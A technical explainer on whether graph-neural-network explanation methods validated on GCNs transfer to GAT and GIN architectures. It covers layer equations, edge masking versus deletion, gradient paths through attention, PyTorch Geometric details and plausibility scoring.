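# Whether explainers that work for graph convolutional networks transfer to graph attention and graph isomorphism networks

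## Graph neural networks and post-hoc explainers

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, or papers and the citations between them. A trained GNN outputs a prediction without a reason for it. A post-hoc explainer is a method for explaining a trained model's predictions without changing the model, usually by identifying the nodes or edges that mattered most.

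Much of the early testing of these explainers used one GNN architecture, the graph convolutional network (GCN). An explainer transfers if it scores about as well on another architecture as it did on GCN. Suppose an explainer did well on a GCN that sorts molecules into mutagenic and harmless, picking out the nitro groups that chemists already suspected. If a chemist replaces the GCN with a graph attention network (GAT) or a graph isomorphism network (GIN), the explainer still runs and highlights a piece of the molecule, but the result may be less trustworthy. Whether explainers transfer seems to depend on the dataset as well as the architecture, and GAT has had less testing than GIN.

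### Graphs and message passing

Each node carries a list of numbers, its feature vector. In a molecule the vector may encode the chemical element; in a citation network it may record which words a paper contains. The model revises these vectors in rounds, or layers. In each layer every node collects its neighbours' vectors, condenses them into one, and merges the result with its own. This scheme is message passing. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one layer as

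$$a_v = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v' = \text{COMBINE}(h_v, a_v)$$

where $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the prime marks the updated vector. After one layer a node's vector reflects its direct neighbours, and after $L$ layers it reflects everything within $L$ steps. That region is the node's computation graph. Nothing outside it can affect the node's final vector, so an explainer of a single node's prediction need not search any further.

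In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node from that node's final vector. In graph classification, it predicts one label for the whole graph, so it needs a readout step to combine all the node vectors into one. The readout typically takes their sum, mean or maximum. It is chosen separately from the layer type, so two models described as "a GCN" and "a GIN" may differ in their readouts as well as their layers. Xu and colleagues sum the node vectors on molecule and protein datasets, average them on social networks, and concatenate the readouts from all layers. Other groups take the maximum over the last layer only.

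### The GCN, GAT and GIN layers

The three architectures differ mainly in how much weight a node gives to each neighbour. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, let the shape of the graph fix the weights. For a single node, the GCN layer is

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v\, \tilde d_u}}\; W h_u\Big)$$

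Here $W$ is a matrix of trained weights that all nodes share, and $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The term $\tilde d_u$ is the number of $u$'s neighbours plus one, because the layer also links every node to itself. A neighbour with many connections counts for less. Training changes $W$ but not the fractions.

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute the weights from the node features instead:

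$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{a}^{T}[W h_v \,\|\, W h_u])\big)}{\sum_{k \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \exp\big(\text{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{a}^{T}[W h_v \,\|\, W h_k])\big)}, \qquad h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\Big)$$

The attention coefficient $\alpha_{vu}$ is the weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$. The trained vector $\mathbf{a}$ turns a pair of node vectors into a score ($^T$ is the transpose, and $\|$ places two vectors end to end). LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. Dividing by the total makes each node's coefficients sum to 1. A GAT layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own $W$ and $\mathbf{a}$, so an edge has several coefficients per layer.

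The GIN layer of Xu and colleagues has no neighbour weights at all:

$$h_v' = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\, h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big)$$

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network. The number $\epsilon$, either trained or fixed, sets how much weight the node's own vector gets relative to its neighbours' vectors.

In this example, node $v$ has three neighbours, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each node's vector is a single number, which is 1 for $v$, 2 for both $a$ and $b$, and 4 for $c$. Nodes $a$ and $b$ have three neighbours each, while $c$ is a hub with fifteen. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, we set $W = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$ and the attention vector to $(0, \ln 2)$. The activation is ReLU, and GIN's small network returns its input unchanged.

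For GCN, $\tilde d$ is 4 for $v$, $a$ and $b$ and 16 for $c$, so the weights are 1/4 for the first three nodes and $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 16} = 1/8$ for $c$. For GAT, the exponentials are $2^1$, $2^2$, $2^2$ and $2^4$, which total 26. Dividing each by 26 gives the coefficients.

| Layer | Weight on $v$ | on $a$ | on $b$ | on $c$ | New value of $v$ | Share from $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 29% |
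| GAT | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 3.15 | 78% |
| GIN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 44% |

In the GCN, each of the three neighbours contributes 0.5, because $c$'s lower weight cancels out its larger feature. In the GAT, almost all of the contribution comes from $c$. An explanation that ranked $c$ far above $a$ and $b$ would therefore be right for the GAT but wrong for the GCN, even though the graph and features are the same.

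### Why GIN adds instead of averaging

Averaging discards the number of neighbours. If each neighbour of $v$ is duplicated, the features 2, 2, 4 become 2, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, and the mean stays at 8/3 while the sum goes from 8 to 16. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that a mean gives two neighbourhoods the same result whenever they have the same features in the same proportions. They compare networks' ability to tell graphs apart with that of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels each node according to the labels around it. A network that aggregates over neighbours can separate only graphs that the test separates, and GIN, with enough layers, can separate all of them.

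Adding up neighbours' features does not always distinguish one neighbourhood from another, since 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 give the same total. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states that when neighbourhoods have bounded size and features come from a countable set, some encoding of the features gives every distinct neighbourhood a unique sum, but no encoding does the same for the mean. GIN's small network serves partly to learn such an encoding for the next layer.

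The difference can be very large. Xu and colleagues gave every node the same feature in REDDIT-BINARY, a set of 2,000 discussion threads. GIN classified 92.4% of test graphs correctly, while the versions that average got 50.0%, no better than guessing. With node degrees as features, an averaging version rose to 71.2%. The gap is mostly small on other datasets. GIN scored 89.4% on the molecule dataset MUTAG and 76.2% on PROTEINS, compared with 85.6% and 76.0% for the GCN-like version. When features vary and rarely repeat, a mean separates neighbourhoods about as well as a sum.

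These results need some care when applied to the other two architectures. Xu and colleagues simplify GCN to a plain mean. In the worked example, the GCN weights sum to 7/8 and would change with the neighbours' degrees, so a real GCN keeps some information about node degree. Their analysis does not cover attention, but the simplest case follows from the GAT formula. The coefficients sum to 1, so a node whose neighbours all share its features gets the same output with two neighbours as with two hundred.

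### Families of explainers

Gradient methods measure how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to small changes in the model's inputs or internal vectors. Grad-CAM, which was adapted from image recognition, uses the node vectors of the last layer. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) gives the importance of node $i$ as $\text{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k h_{i,k}\big)$, where $h_{i,k}$ is the $k$-th entry of the node's vector and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry (not an attention weight). Grad-CAM produces one score per node and takes little compute.

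Mask methods search for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. The best known is GNNExplainer, by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. Its objective is

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

where $Y$ is the predicted label, $G_S$ a candidate subgraph and $X_S$ the features of its nodes. $MI$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H$ is entropy, the measure of that uncertainty. The model is fixed, so $H(Y)$ is a constant, and the task reduces to finding the subgraph that leaves the model least uncertain. A graph has far too many subgraphs to try them all. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no choice of edges by an edge mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each edge that weakens its messages. The loss they minimise by gradient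 descent amounts to

$$\min_{M}\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \text{sigmoid}(M),\; X = X_c\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained model, $y$ is the label being explained, $A_c$ is the binary adjacency matrix of the computation graph, and $X_c$ holds the node features. $M$ contains one learnable number per possible edge, the sigmoid maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Penalty terms push the mask towards few edges and towards values near 0 or 1. A threshold then removes edges with low mask values. GNNExplainer can learn a second mask over node features in the same way. It optimises from scratch for each prediction, taking 100 to 300 steps.

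PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, uses nearly the same objective as GNNExplainer but trains one small network over many predictions rather than optimising separately for each one. The network computes an edge's importance from the final vectors of the two nodes it connects and, for node classification, the vector of the node being explained. Once trained, it handles new graphs without further optimisation, and was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer in the paper's experiments. The node vectors come from the model being explained, so changing the architecture changes PGExplainer's input as well as the function it has to explain.

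Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, search over whole subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, starts from the full graph and removes nodes one by one. Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs, directs the effort towards removals that have paid off so far. Each connected subgraph $G_i$ gets a score based on the Shapley value, a game-theoretic rule for dividing a joint gain among players:

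$$\text{Score}(G_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(S_t \cup G_i) - f(S_t)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the model's predicted probability and $S_t$ is a random selection of nodes from the subgraph's surroundings. The score is the average change in $f$ when the subgraph is added to $S_t$, which Yuan and colleagues compute over $T = 100$ draws in their experiments. To leave a node out, they set its features to zero and keep its edges. The method is slow, taking 78 seconds per molecule on one dataset, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer.

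Decomposition methods split up the output score. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score back from the output one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) adapts this to graphs as GNN-LRP, which assigns shares of the score to walks. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, along which information travelled to the output. The rule for dividing the score uses the layer's own weights. One variant, LRP-$\gamma$, replaces $W$ by $W + \gamma \max(0, W)$, which favours positive weights. GNN-LRP therefore has no single rule. The 2020 paper gives separate rules for three types of GNN, and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) also notes that the rule depends on the structure of the network.

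Surrogate methods fit a simpler, readable model to the GNN's behaviour around one input and present it as the explanation. PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai, 2020) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, with conditional probabilities attached. *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2022) describes the steps. PGM-Explainer repeatedly perturbs the features of randomly chosen nodes and records which nodes it perturbed and the effect on the prediction. It then narrows the records down to the relevant variables and fits the Bayesian network to them.

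Longa and colleagues classify explainers differently. They group masks and subgraph search together as perturbation methods and add a family of generators, which build an explanation piece by piece. Their example, RG-Explainer, does this with reinforcement learning.

### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer model-agnostic, Vu and Thai say the same of PGM-Explainer, and Luo and colleagues describe PGExplainer as applicable to all kinds of GNNs. They establish that each method can be run on any model in a broad class. For GNNExplainer, that class is every GNN that computes messages, aggregates them and updates its nodes, and the listed examples include GCN, attention networks and, by citation, GIN. Being able to run a method on every model in the class does not mean it works equally well on all of them. Only a test on several architectures can support that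 stronger claim.

Even in the weaker sense, explainers are model-agnostic to different degrees. SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer need only the model's inputs and outputs, while Grad-CAM needs gradients and the last layer's vectors. GNNExplainer needs gradients and a way to weaken the messages on each edge, and weakening an edge has a different effect in a plain sum than in an average whose weights must add up to 1. GNN-LRP needs a new rule for each kind of layer, so it is not model-agnostic in either sense.

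GNNExplainer's derivation shows why the method can run on a network without explaining it well. The step from random subgraphs to a single soft mask assumes convexity, which Ying and colleagues acknowledge neural networks do not satisfy. They justify the step by reporting that the optimisation often settled on good explanations in their experiments. That is reasonable, but it is evidence only about the networks they trained. Changing the type of layer changes the loss surface, and the mathematics does not guarantee that the optimiser will find equally good explanations there.

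SubgraphX doesn't use gradients, but it has settings that can differ between models. Yuan and colleagues used one value of the search's exploration parameter for their GAT and one of their GCNs, and another for the remaining models. They also reversed the order of node removal for one GCN. These changes are legitimate, but they mean that "the same explainer" on two models may be the same code with different settings.

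### Which architectures the early papers tested

The papers that introduced the best-known explainers contain little evidence on transfer. Ying and colleagues train one GNN per dataset and never name its type. They use GAT only as a baseline, training separate attention networks and taking the attention coefficients as explanations. They list "Can it explain predictions made by different GNNs?" among the questions for their experiments but report no experiment that compares GNN types. Luo and colleagues follow much the same design, with a three-layer network labelled only "GNN" and a separate attention network for the baseline. Each explainer was therefore first tested on one unnamed type of network, and the papers do not establish that it was a GCN.

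Yuan and colleagues explain all three architectures, but mostly on different datasets. Four of their six models are GCNs. The one GIN classifies MUTAG molecules, and the one GAT classifies sentences by sentiment, with each sentence turned into a graph of words. Only MUTAG was used with two architectures, GCN and GIN, and the difference in their test accuracy (92% for the GCN, 100% for the GIN) complicates the comparison. SubgraphX had the highest fidelity (how well an explanation captures what the model uses) in five of the six experiments, including those on the GIN and the GAT. This is encouraging, but SubgraphX could still rank first on a new architecture if every explainer did worse there. The paper's most striking result, a fidelity of 0.55 for SubgraphX against 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer, comes from a GCN.

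Comparing MUTAG results across papers can also mislead, because the name refers to different datasets. Both Yuan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues use it for a set of 188 molecules, while both Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use it for a set of 4,337.

Early benchmark studies were also narrow. According to Longa and colleagues, the 2020 survey that gave the field its standard classification of explainers evaluated only a simple GCN, and later studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues also used a single architecture. Li and colleagues were the first to compare several architectures, using three explainers on node classification only. Rathee and colleagues tested nine explainers on four architectures, covering both node and graph classification, but did not try to explain the differences between architectures. Longa and colleagues studied these differences using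 twelve explainers, six datasets and eight architectures, including GCN, GAT and GIN.

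## How explainers act on GCN, GAT and GIN layers

Some layers allow an edge mask to be applied at more than one point. In a GCN, the mask can act before or after the layer computes its degree weights. In a GAT, it can act before or after the softmax that turns scores into attention coefficients. A GIN computes no such weights, so the mask can act at only one point. Few users choose the point deliberately, because the software they run determines it.

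### Where the edge mask enters

PyTorch Geometric (PyG) is an open-source library for building GNNs that includes GNNExplainer and other explainers. *PyG 2.0* (Fey, Sunil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the library masks edges. It splits each layer into a function that produces one message per edge and a step that combines the messages at each node. In explanation mode, it inserts between them a function that can rescale the messages, perturb them or record attention coefficients.

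The order of operations is visible in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*. The layer first computes every message. A function named `explain_message` then passes the mask through a sigmoid and multiplies each message by its edge's value, and only after that does the layer add the messages up. By this point a GCN message already includes its degree weight. A GAT message already includes its attention coefficient, since the layer in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gat_conv* runs the softmax before it builds any messages. Writing $m_{vu}$ for the mask value on the edge from $u$ to $v$, the masked layers are

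$$\text{GCN:}\quad h_v' = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\tilde d_v} W h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_{vu}\, \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\, W h_u\Big)$$

$$\text{GAT:}\quad h_v' = \sigma\Big(\alpha_{vv} W h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_{vu}\, \alpha_{vu}\, W h_u\Big)$$

$$\text{GIN:}\quad h_v' = \text{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon) h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_{vu}\, h_u\Big)$$

An edge mask does not change a node's own term in any of the three layers. PyTorch Geometric gives the self-loops (links from a node to itself) in GCN and GAT a fixed mask value of 1. GIN adds the node's own vector after summing the neighbours, as PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gin_conv* shows, so the mask does not apply to it. An edge mask therefore cannot show that a node's own features decided the prediction. This matters on Infection, a synthetic dataset that Longa and colleagues use, where one class consists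 of infected nodes. The correct explanation for an infected node is the node itself, with no edges.

A single edge mask also applies to the whole network. In the version of PyG packaged by Debian, a Linux distribution, every message-passing layer uses the same mask, and every attention head in a GAT uses the same value for a given edge. If an edge matters in the first layer but not in the second, its mask value has to be a compromise between the two.

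The published formula for GNNExplainer, by Ying and colleagues, applies the mask to the adjacency matrix. The effect depends on how the model uses that matrix. PyTorch Geometric's GCN layer, *GCNConv*, accepts edge weights and computes each node's degree as the sum of its edge weights. A mask supplied as edge weights would therefore change the degrees, whereas a mask applied in explanation mode does not. The formula is incomplete for a GAT because the standard GAT layer uses the adjacency matrix only to determine which nodes are neighbours, so an entry of 0.3 has no defined meaning until a programmer chooses one.

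### Masking an edge and deleting it

In a GIN layer, setting an edge's mask to 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge. Either way, the neighbour's vector drops out of the sum and the sum shrinks, which may be one cause of low fidelity scores.

In a GCN, deletion also changes the weights of the other messages. Suppose a node has three neighbours, so that its degree with self-loop is 4. Deleting one edge lowers the degree to 3, and the weight on each remaining neighbour $u$ rises by about 15%, from $1/\sqrt{4 \tilde d_u}$ to $1/\sqrt{3 \tilde d_u}$. The weight on the node's own vector rises by a third, from 1/4 to 1/3. Masking the edge leaves these weights unchanged. The difference between deletion and masking is largest for nodes with few neighbours, such as atoms in a molecule. If a node has two neighbours, deleting one edge raises the weight on the other neighbour by 22%, but if it has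 fifteen, the remaining weights rise by only 3%.

GAT redistributes more weight when an edge is deleted. If a node's attention coefficients are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting the first edge makes the softmax rescale the other three to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Masking that edge after the softmax leaves them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5, whereas the coefficients on an unmasked graph always sum to 1. In general, deleting an edge with coefficient $\alpha$ multiplies every other coefficient by $1/(1-\alpha)$, so deletion and masking differ most on the edges that receive the most attention.

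The table gives the new value of $v$ after one layer in the earlier example, where $v$ has the value 1, $a$ and $b$ have 2, and the hub $c$ has 4.

| Change to the input | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | 3.15 | 9 |
| Mask the edge to $c$ | 1.25 | 0.69 | 5 |
| Set the feature of $c$ to 0 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 5 |
| Delete the edge to $c$ | 1.49 | 1.80 | 5 |
| Mask the edge to $a$ | 1.25 | 2.85 | 7 |
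| Delete the edge to $a$ | 1.49 | 3.36 | 7 |
| Mask the edges to $a$ and $b$ | 0.75 | 2.54 | 5 |
| Keep only $v$, $c$ and their edge | 2.50 | 3.67 | 5 |

In the GAT, the estimated effect of the edge to $a$ changes sign depending on whether the edge is masked or deleted. Masking it lowers $v$ from 3.15 to 2.85, which suggests that $a$ pushes the value up. Deleting it raises $v$ to 3.36, because most of the attention that $a$ received now goes to $c$. Since masking subtracts a neighbour's contribution and deletion moves the weighted average away from that neighbour's value, any neighbour with a positive value below the average will look helpful under masking and harmful under deletion.

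Masking the edge from $c$ also doesn't remove all of $c$'s influence on $v$ in the GAT, because the softmax denominator still includes the score of $c$. With the mask at 0, raising the feature of $c$ from 4 to 5 still lowers $v$ from 0.69 to 0.43. In the GCN, the masked edge affects $v$ only by adding to the degree count, which doesn't depend on the feature of $c$.

SubgraphX leaves a node out by zeroing its features, as in the row with a zeroed feature. In the first layer of a GCN or GIN, this makes the node's outgoing messages zero, as a mask would. In the GAT, $c$ still receives some attention weight, since its exponential is $2^0 = 1$ out of a total of 11, and the result lies between those of masking and deletion. But in a network with more layers, the zeroed node collects its neighbours' vectors in the first layer and passes them on in the second.

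In the last row, $c$ has one neighbour left instead of fifteen, so its GCN weight rises from 1/8 to 1/2 and its contribution from 0.5 to 2. As a result, the GCN gives a larger output for the explanation than for the whole graph. A mask that keeps the same edge gives 0.75, less than half the original value.

### Optimising one way and scoring the other

These differences matter because explainers and their evaluations often use different operations. GNNExplainer optimises a soft mask, whereas Longa and colleagues score explanations on subgraphs. They convert each edge mask to a node mask by giving every node the average value of its edges, then cut the graph at 99 thresholds. The fidelity score depends on how the predicted probability changes across those cuts. If the edge mask came from PyG's explanation mode, the explainer optimised it on a different computation from the one used in the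 evaluation.

Suppose a GAT classifier returns "positive" whenever $v$ exceeds 1. Masking the edge to $c$ lowers $v$ to 0.69 and flips the prediction, so a mask optimiser would tend to keep that edge. Deleting the edge instead gives a $v$ of 1.80 and leaves the prediction unchanged, so a deletion test would count the edge as unnecessary. The explainer would then score poorly on that test even though it solved its own optimisation problem correctly.

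GIN does not have this mismatch when the evaluation removes only edges, so the mismatch cannot explain a low GIN score in such a test. Removing whole nodes can cause a mismatch, because a node whose edges all have mask 0 keeps its own vector, and in graph classification the readout still includes that vector. Removing the node removes its vector and, with a mean readout, also changes the number the readout divides by. Longa and colleagues used a mean readout on three of their four graph-classification datasets and a sum on the fourth, so even their GIN scores involve some difference between masking and removal.

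The right operation depends on the question. Masking after the softmax measures how much a message contributed to the model's prediction with the attention pattern held fixed, while deletion measures what the model would have predicted on a smaller graph. Deletion is probably the better choice for someone who wants to tell a chemist that a fragment of a molecule is enough for the prediction.

It is possible to bring the optimiser into line with a deletion test. For a GCN, a user can supply the mask as edge weights, which count towards the degrees. An edge with weight 0 then behaves exactly as if it were absent. For a GAT, one can multiply the exponentials by the mask before the softmax:

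$$\alpha_{vu}^{(m)} = \frac{m_{vu} \exp(s_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} m_{vk} \exp(s_{vk})}$$

where $s_{vu}$ is the score of the edge after LeakyReLU and $m_{vv} = 1$. At $m_{vu} = 0$ this equals deletion. The choice also affects intermediate values. With a mask of 0.5 on the edge to $c$, the example GAT gives 2.78 when the mask acts before the softmax and 1.92 when it acts after. PyTorch Geometric lets users replace `explain_message` separately for each layer. A replacement for GAT could divide the masked messages by the sum of the masked coefficients at each node, which has the same effect as the formula.

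Matching the operations only ensures that soft and hard masks give the same result when every mask value is 0 or 1. A network that gives sensible outputs with every edge's mask value near 0.4 may still behave differently once a threshold has deleted half of the edges.

### Two gradient paths in GAT

Gradient methods avoid the choice between masking and deletion, but they meet the attention mechanism in another way. In a GCN layer, a small change in a neighbour's features reaches $v$ through the message alone, scaled by a degree weight that does not depend on features. GIN works the same way, with a weight of 1 before the small network. In a GAT the neighbour's features determine both the message and the coefficient that multiplies it. Let $z_v = \sum_k \alpha_{vk} W h_k$ be the output before the activation. For a neighbour $u$,

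$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_u} = \underbrace{\alpha_{vu} W}_{\text{message path}} + \underbrace{\alpha_{vu}\,(W h_u - z_v)\,\frac{\partial s_{vu}}{\partial h_u}}_{\text{attention path}}$$

The second term comes from differentiating the softmax. Raising the score of $u$ shifts weight to it from the other nodes, which pulls the average towards $W h_u$. The term is therefore zero when $W h_u$ equals the average and grows with the distance between them.

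In the running example, $z_v = 3.15$ and each node's score is $\ln 2$ times its feature. The receiving node's own feature does not appear in its neighbours' scores here, so the formula also holds for $v$ itself.

| Feature changed | GCN gradient | GIN gradient | GAT, message path | GAT, attention path | GAT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| $a$ (same for $b$) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
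| $c$ | 0.125 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

For $c$ the two paths reinforce each other. For $a$ they nearly cancel, so a gradient explanation would make $a$ look irrelevant even though its message accounts for about a tenth of the output. For $v$ the attention path outweighs the other, and the gradient is negative because a higher feature at $v$ draws attention away from $c$ and lowers the result. Simple gradient explainers can take the largest absolute value across a node's features, which hides the sign. Guided backpropagation, another gradient method that Longa and colleagues tested, sets negative gradients to zero as it works backwards through the network, so it would drop the contribution of $v$ here.

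In a GAT, the total gradient correctly measures how the output responds to small changes in features, but it does not separate the effect of a neighbour's message from the neighbour's effect on the attention coefficients. Holding the coefficients constant during the backward pass would isolate the message path but ignore part of what the GAT does.

An edge gradient taken through PyG's mask has the opposite limitation. PyG applies the mask after the softmax, so within a layer the gradient covers only the message. For the edge to $a$, it equals $\alpha_{va} h_a = 0.31$, which is clearly positive, while the gradient for the feature of $a$ is close to zero and deleting the edge gives the opposite sign. Node-based and edge-based gradient explainers are therefore likely to disagree somewhat on the same GAT, even when neither contains an error. In deeper networks, the edge gradient also includes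 some effect on attention, because a mask in the first layer changes the vectors from which the second layer computes its attention.

Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input, has a related problem. The usual baseline sets all features to zero. There, every neighbour in the example has the same score, so the GAT gives each of the four nodes a coefficient of 0.25, compared with 0.62 for $c$ on the real input. The explanation therefore averages over attention patterns that the model did not use for this prediction. In a GCN, the degree weights stay constant along the path.

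Grad-CAM mostly avoids this issue in graph classification. It uses the last layer's node vectors, so its gradient passes through the readout and the final classifier but not through any attention coefficient. The type of layer still affects the vectors themselves. Longa and colleagues note that Grad-CAM can also be applied to earlier layers. In a GAT, the gradient would then also pass through attention coefficients.

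### Layers that accept no edge weights

Some explainers fail on certain layers because those layers don't accept the input the explainer needs. An edge-gradient method differentiates the prediction with respect to a weight on each edge, so the layer must accept edge weights. PyTorch Geometric's *GNN Cheatsheet* distinguishes layers that accept edge weights (one number per edge) from layers that accept edge features (a list of numbers per edge). The library's GCN layer accepts edge weights, its GAT layer optionally accepts edge features, and its basic GIN layer accepts only node features and a list of edges.

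Passing an edge mask to a GAT layer as edge features can fail without raising an error. In PyTorch Geometric, edge features enter the attention score through a trained matrix, which exists only if the user declared the number of edge features when building the layer. Without that matrix, the layer ignores the mask, so the prediction is the same whatever the mask contains and there is no useful gradient. If the matrix exists, the gradient measures how an edge feature shifts the attention, not how important the edge is.

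Lack of support for edge weights probably explains several blank cells in the appendix of Longa and colleagues. They ran two edge-gradient methods, a plain gradient and integrated gradients, which they state apply only if the GNN supports edge weights. Neither method has scores for GIN on any of the four graph-classification datasets, or for GAT on House-Color, the only one of those datasets where the GAT reached the required training accuracy of 95%. Both methods have scores for GCN and for GraphConv, whose formula includes an edge weight. Longa and colleagues don't explain the blanks, but this pattern is what one would expect if their layers took the same inputs as PyG's.

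It does not cover every blank. GNNExplainer has no scores on the Chebyshev network, an older relative of GCN, although both edge-gradient methods ran on it. The edge-gradient methods have no scores on MinCutPool, which consists of GCN layers with a pooling step that merges nodes between them. RG-Explainer has no scores on Infection for any architecture, including GCN. A crossed-out cell, unlike a blank, means that the explainer ran but Longa and colleagues discarded its output because the largest and smallest importance differed by less than 0.001.

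Missing scores make an architecture's average harder to interpret. In graph classification, the two edge-gradient methods produced the best overall results, one for plausibility (how well an explanation matches the expected part of the graph) and the other for fidelity, but neither contributed to the averages for GIN or GAT. On the Grid dataset, where the model has to detect a 3 × 3 grid attached to a random graph, eight explainers have plausibility scores for both GCN and GIN. Those eight average 0.67 on GCN and 0.49 on GIN, so on this dataset, at least, the missing methods do not account for GIN's lower average.

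A wrapper described by Fey and colleagues can also avoid the gaps. It connects PyTorch Geometric (PyG) to Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch models. The wrapper gives every edge a mask value of 1 and applies the mask to the messages in each layer, which lets gradient methods run on layers that have no input for edge weights. However, in explanation mode PyG rejects models compiled with TorchScript, and a layer written outside PyG's message-passing class would need its own masking code.

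For a GCN, however, the wrapper's gradient differs from the gradient with respect to the edge weights, which also includes their effect on the node degrees. In the running example, the edges to $a$ and $c$ tie, each with a gradient of 0.50 through the message mask. If each undirected edge has one weight, the edge-weight gradients are 0.19 for $a$ and 0.23 for $c$, so $c$ ranks first. Using edge weights for GCN and the wrapper for GIN and GAT would therefore compare two different explainers under one name.

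## How to test whether an explainer transfers

Suppose a chemist runs the same explainer on a GCN and a GIN, and it highlights different atoms for each. The explainer may have failed on one of the models, or the models may rely on different parts of the molecule, in which case both explanations could be right. A test of transfer therefore has to measure the quality of the explanations separately from their similarity, and count only a drop in quality against the explainer.

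### Different explanations that are both right

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, trained a GIN, a GraphConv network and a graph echo state network (GESN), whose message-passing weights stay at their initial random values. In one dataset, BA2grid, the networks had to detect whether a random graph had a 3 × 3 grid attached. All three classified every graph correctly, but a network can do this without detecting the grid, using only the average number of neighbours per node. That average is between 1.87 and 1.93 in graphs without a grid and between 2.20 and 2.40 in graphs with one.

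Fontanesi and colleagues compared each network's explanations with both kinds of evidence. The scores below are for class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that uses the weights of the final classifier. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and random explanations score about 0.5.

| Network | Match with the grid | Match with nodes that have many neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.81 | 1.00 |
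| GIN | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| GraphConv | 1.00 | 0.73 |

CAM probably works well on the GESN, and the GESN probably uses the shortcut. Someone who checked only against the grid would instead conclude that CAM works worse on the GESN.

But explanations alone cannot show which evidence a network uses. On the same GIN, integrated gradients matched the well-connected nodes perfectly and the grid less well (0.86), the reverse of CAM. Fontanesi and colleagues attribute this to using gradients on nodes whose features carry no information. A more direct check is to change the graph so that the two kinds of evidence disagree. One could add edges to a graph that has no grid, without creating one, until the average passes 2.2. If the network then predicts a grid, it was relying on the number of edges.

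### Plausibility

The scores in the table are plausibility scores. Longa and colleagues use the same definition,

$$P = \text{AucROC}(G_{\exp}, \overline{G}_{\exp})$$

where $G_{\exp}$ holds the explainer's score for each node and $\overline{G}_{\exp}$ marks the nodes of the known motif. The ROC curve shows, as the cutoff falls, what share of the motif's nodes the explanation includes and what share of the other nodes it includes by mistake. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen motif node scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside the motif, with ties counting as half.

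If three motif nodes score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four other nodes score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they form twelve pairs of one motif node and one other node. The motif node scores higher in eleven of them, so the plausibility is 11/12, or 0.92. Plausibility depends only on the order of the scores. Where a prediction has several valid explanations, such as different paths from an infected node, Longa and colleagues count only the best match.

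### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and the F1 score

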